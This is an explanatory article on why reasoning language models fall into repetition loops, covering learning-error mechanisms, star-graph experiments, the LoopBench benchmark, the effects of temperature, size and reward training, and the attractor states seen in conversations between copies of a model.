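A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. They describe two ways such errors could cause loops.

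Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it does something easy that makes no progress, such as restating the problem. Across the training examples, n different steps are correct equally often, but the student can't tell which one a given context calls for. Likelihood training then has it minimise

−p ln q₀ − (1 − p)(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ,

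where q₀ is the student's probability for the easy step and qᵢ its probability for hard step i. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. The student learns the right probability for the easy step but divides the rest among all the hard ones.

With n = 10 and p = 0.3, the teacher takes the correct step 70% of the time, so it always makes progress under greedy decoding. The student gives the easy step a probability of 30% and each hard step only 7%, so under greedy decoding it always picks the easy step and makes no progress. The easy step is the student's most likely choice whenever n exceeds (1 − p)/p, or about 2.3 here, so three candidate steps would be enough. The table shows how temperature affects the student.

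| Temperature | Easy step | Correct step | Easy steps in a row, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.07% | 145 |

At a temperature of 1, the loop is gone, but the student still takes the correct step only a tenth as often as the teacher. This fits what Pipis and colleagues saw in the real models, where higher temperatures removed most loops but the OpenThinker students still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. The researchers therefore call temperature a stopgap.

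They tested the idea by training small models, with about 85 million parameters, to find their way through a star-shaped graph. The start node leads to a root, where five paths branch out, one of them to the goal. The training examples are walks that move one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice of path at the root. If the model can't learn that choice, it should give each path a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

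Under greedy decoding the models did bounce between the start and the root, and they reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although a blind guess at the root would succeed in 20%. With shorter paths, the model could learn the right choice, and it hardly looped at all. A version whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths reached the goal in 72% of cases at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the team retrained the models after finding a padding error.)

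### Mistakes that return

Loops also appeared when there was no hard choice to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks picked a path at random, followed it to the end and went back to the root if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability at every visit to the root. The trained model came close, but it slightly favoured some paths and tended to favour the same ones at the next visit. Greedy decoding turned this preference into a loop. The model went down its most-visited path almost 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. At every positive temperature tested, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

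To check whether the model was just copying its own earlier choice, Pipis and colleagues looked at the runner-up, which greedy decoding never selects. The runner-up was the same at 60% of consecutive visits, whereas a random one would match roughly a quarter of the time. So the preference was partly in the model from the beginning. When the training walks slightly favoured paths they had not yet visited, greedy decoding stopped repeating paths and always reached the goal.

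Neither mechanism depends on self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a sentence raises its probability, as Xu and colleagues measured in earlier models. In the star graph, self-reinforcement appeared only when the training data included some loops, though one looping walk per thousand examples was enough. The probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant or fell. This supports Li and colleagues' view that models learn to repeat from repetitive data, at least for a small model trained only on this task.

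There is less evidence from real answers, because nobody can list all the steps a real model might take. In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B was working on a problem about pairing letters and kept repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had this student model and its teacher each continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight.

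In a second case, however, QwQ-32B also got stuck in all five greedy continuations once the student had begun repeating a line of failed sums. A model can therefore get stuck in a loop that it would probably not have entered on its own, which is some evidence that the two models share a basin.

### A benchmark built to cause loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that make models loop as often as possible. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are long calculations, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to track many steps or conditions, such as the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about people who lie. The instructions tell the model to show every intermediate step.

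The table gives the rates of two kinds of loop in models from 2024 and 2025. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, one or more sentences keep recurring. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings.

| Type of model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Base (3 models) | 14–21% | 0.2–2.1% |
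| Instruction-tuned (5 models) | 18–25% | 0–2.9% |
| Open reasoning (12 models) | 9–30% | 4–45% |
| Commercial, reasoning on (6 models) | 4–19% | 0.3–4.9% |
| Commercial, reasoning off (6 models) | 7–19% | 0–1.4% |

Statement loops are clearly a problem of reasoning models. Numerical loops occur in other models too, but some of them may not be failures. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct expansion is 700 zeros, and a model that writes each digit as a token would be counted as looping even though its answer is correct. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) avoids a similar error, counting the zeros of an unfinished number as a loop, by requiring loops to cover at least 30 tokens. The 700 zeros would still exceed that minimum.

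Among the commercial systems, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped least, at about 5% with reasoning on and 7% with it off. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash looped most, at 23% with reasoning on and 21% with it off. These figures describe 2025 systems, and the companies have since released newer models. Decoding settings differed between the commercial and open models, so the figures don't show that commercial models are inherently more stable.

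For most open models, a higher temperature reduced looping. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers looped on 92% of problems at a temperature of 0.1, 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1. In Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, although statement loops fell from 33% to 9%.

### Do size and distillation matter?

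Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less and that distilled models, which are trained on a teacher model's answers, are especially prone to loops. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What counts as a loop | Task and decoding |
|---|---|---|
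| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30 tokens at least 20 times | Competition mathematics, temperatures from 0 to 1, no repetition penalty |
| Duan and colleagues | Digits that repeat for over 500 tokens, or recurring sentences | Mainly LoopBench, temperatures from 0.1 to 1, repetition penalty of 1.1 |

Both teams tested some of the same models on AIME problems and got very different results. Pipis and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student looped in 49% of answers under greedy decoding, while Duan and colleagues found a rate of 17% at a temperature of 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the rates were 37% and 10%. The repetition penalty probably explains much of the difference, though Duan and colleagues used only the 30 problems from 2025, so a single answer can shift their rate by three percentage points.

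The effect of size is clearer when we separate the two kinds of loop. Duan and colleagues measured these LoopBench figures at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model family | Kind of loop | 7–8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen students of DeepSeek-R1 | Statement | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| | Numerical | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 | Statement | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| | Numerical | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |

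In both families, larger models have fewer statement loops. In Qwen3, however, numerical loops increase with size, so the total does not fall. The decline in statement loops matches the results of Pipis and colleagues, whose mathematics problems rarely require hundreds of digits. At a temperature of 0.1, this decline occurs only between the smallest models and those with 14 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues offer evidence against distillation as a cause of looping. A Qwen3-8B model trained on answers from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on only 15% of LoopBench problems, compared with 29% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. This shows that a distilled model can be stable. Duan and colleagues did not compare this student with its teacher under the same settings, so the result doesn't contradict the claim by Pipis and colleagues that students loop more than their own teachers.

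*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, November 2026) also finds an effect of model size. The study gave seven open models from 2025 a set of programming tasks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 32,000 tokens, and counted how often each model reached the limit while still reasoning. In the Qwen3 family, this became much rarer from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters on every benchmark. Of the answers that reached the limit this way, 94% contained a loop, defined as a repeated stretch of at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. But long reasoning is not in itself a sign of looping, since 99% of the answers that used more than 16,000 tokens for reasoning and still finished contained no loop.

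Definitions of a loop still vary. *Right On Q* (2026), which had people label answers by hand, sets the threshold at about eight repeats in a row or 1,000 characters. It doesn't count reworded arguments, so a model that restates the same argument in new words for 20,000 tokens would not be classed as looping.

### Before and during a loop

Duan and colleagues also looked inside two reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and Qwen3-8B, as they began to loop. At the first exact repeat, the entropy of the next token drops abruptly towards zero. The model's internal state at a given word also becomes almost identical from one cycle to the next.

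Just before a statement loop, however, the text contains unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to occur where the model is uncertain. The sentences are still worded differently, but the model's internal representations of them already cycle through the same few clusters. Low entropy therefore seems to result from these loops rather than cause them. A model could enter one while its entropy is high, which matters for the theory that reward training causes loops by lowering entropy.

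The early circling could serve as a warning. Duan and colleagues built a detector that caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the first exact repeat, typically 40 or 50 sentences ahead. But it wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal answers, which is too many for a system that cuts answers off automatically.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention, in which the model attends mostly to the first few tokens of the text and to the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repeats, the model takes most of its information from them and becomes more confident in writing another. This is plausible, but the same V shape occurs in normal text, so it can't start a loop alone. The growing attention to repeated text could also be a result of the loop, since copies fill more and more of the context. They did not alter the attention to see whether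 the loop would stop.

After a group of digits had repeated 20 times, they inserted an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer." Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of numerical loops then reached the end of the reasoning within about 4,000 tokens. This suggests that the loops are easier to escape than their description as "nearly inescapable" implies. Most of these loops are therefore not attractors under a disturbance this direct, although smaller changes to the text might still fail to end them.

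Twist and colleagues used an even simpler intervention, inserting the end-of-reasoning marker once a model had used a set number of tokens. This raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter code model by almost 20 percentage points. Prompting models to reason briefly worked much less reliably, and for one model every such request made the problem worse.

Loops begin more gradually in spoken conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. In one of them, the word that later dominated the repetition was usually a common one, such as "yeah" or "of", and the model had been using it more and more before the collapse. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the model's speech, the model used it more often over the next 20 seconds, and the effect grew with the number of insertions.

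### Models that differ by a reward stage

None of these studies was designed to test reward training, but they include a useful pair of models. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning to imitate answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, then used a small amount of reinforcement learning to turn it into Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

| Test | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, greedy | 43% | 45% |
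| LoopBench, temperature 0.1 | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| LoopBench, temperature 0.6 | 41.2% | 41.9% |
| LoopBench, temperature 1 | 47.9% | 43.4% |

The reward stage made no consistent difference. The largest gap, 5.6 points, favours the reward-trained model and is about twice its standard error if each problem counts as one independent trial. This is evidence against a large increase in looping from a short reward stage, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the much longer runs in which entropy falls almost to zero.

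Pipis and colleagues found that both Phi models often solved the problem, began to present the answer and then got stuck repeating a remark about producing it in plain text. As a result, these models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones, while the other families looped more on hard ones. A reward that checked only for a correct answer might do little to discourage a loop that starts after the answer, much as in the training run that collapsed at step 361.

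A weaker comparison is between QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student of DeepSeek-R1, which learned by imitation. On LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6, QwQ-32B had statement loops on 6% of problems and the student had them on 36%. A model trained on reward can evidently have few such loops, but the two models also learned from different data, so the difference may not be due to the training method alone.

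Released reasoning models have more statement loops than their base models. At the same temperature, Qwen3-8B had them on 10.4% of problems and its base version on 1.7%. Several training stages separate the two models, and their answer formats also differ. Commercial systems help separate these influences because some providers let users switch reasoning on or off. In all six pairs that Duan and colleagues tested, statement loops were more common with reasoning on. Turning it on raised the rate from 0.3% to 1.1% for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus and from 1.4% to 4.9% for MiMo-V2-Flash. Writing a long chain of thought therefore seems to create more opportunities for statement loops, whatever the training method.

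Pipis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reward training could still cause loops through the hard-step mechanism. They compare reward training to training a model on the best of several of its own answers. The selected answers act as a slightly better teacher, which the model may fail to copy perfectly. A reward that counts unfinished answers as wrong, as in the Skywork runs, would counteract this effect.

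### Models that talk to themselves

Researchers also look for attractors by connecting two copies of a model and letting them talk without a task. Each reply becomes part of the context for the next, much as a model's earlier output does when it generates a single long text.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which copies of the model talked to each other. The conversations tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near silence, a pattern the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalled expecting this pattern to require much more steering.

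Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the pattern to a small bias that builds up when a model keeps responding to its own output. For example, if a topic starts with a probability of 1% and every turn raises its odds by 30%, the probability reaches 66% after 20 turns and 96% after 30. On this account, training determines the direction of the bias, and the growing context amplifies it.

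Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such endpoints more systematically. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. The debates began close together in the embedding space, then moved towards regions that differed by model. Results were similar when the copies had neutral rather than opposing roles, and when the runs were repeated with three random seeds.

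The statistic they use to support this is weaker evidence than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 whenever the neighbour's endpoints vary at all, and two groups with the same centre and equal spread would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. The regions may still be distinct, as the plots suggest, but this score can't show that they are.

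The endpoints also change between generations of the same product. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests in which Anthropic ran 200 self-conversations per model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, the most common topic was whether the conversation was a performance (about 46%). A companion page, *Section 7*, reports that 55% of conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model, ended in circular talk about being unable to finish.

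In a smaller experiment from February 2026, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* ran many models for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ended up designing procedures and frameworks. When asked to discuss climbing, they began normally but ended up sending each other the same line about how climbing gyms grade their routes. This conversation went from a characteristic topic to an exact loop, so one process can produce both.

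The author also tested Olmo models saved at different stages of training. After supervised tuning, the copies mostly repeated polite phrases or whole paragraphs word for word. Preference tuning made the conversations more varied, and early reward training produced the richest ones, about subjects such as physics and gene editing. After 2,300 steps of reward training, four of five conversations had turned into brief, meditative exchanges about being present and waiting.

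This is the most direct report that longer reward training makes such endpoints more common, but it is based on only five conversations per stage, and the released model seems to have reached the meditative state in only two of five. The report also concerns style more than exact repetition. In a comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader measured repetition by compressing the saved conversations, since repetitive text compresses more. Conversations from the supervised Olmo 3 models shrank by factors of 17 to 57. The factor was 16 after preference tuning and between 15 and 17 at the reward-training checkpoints compared.
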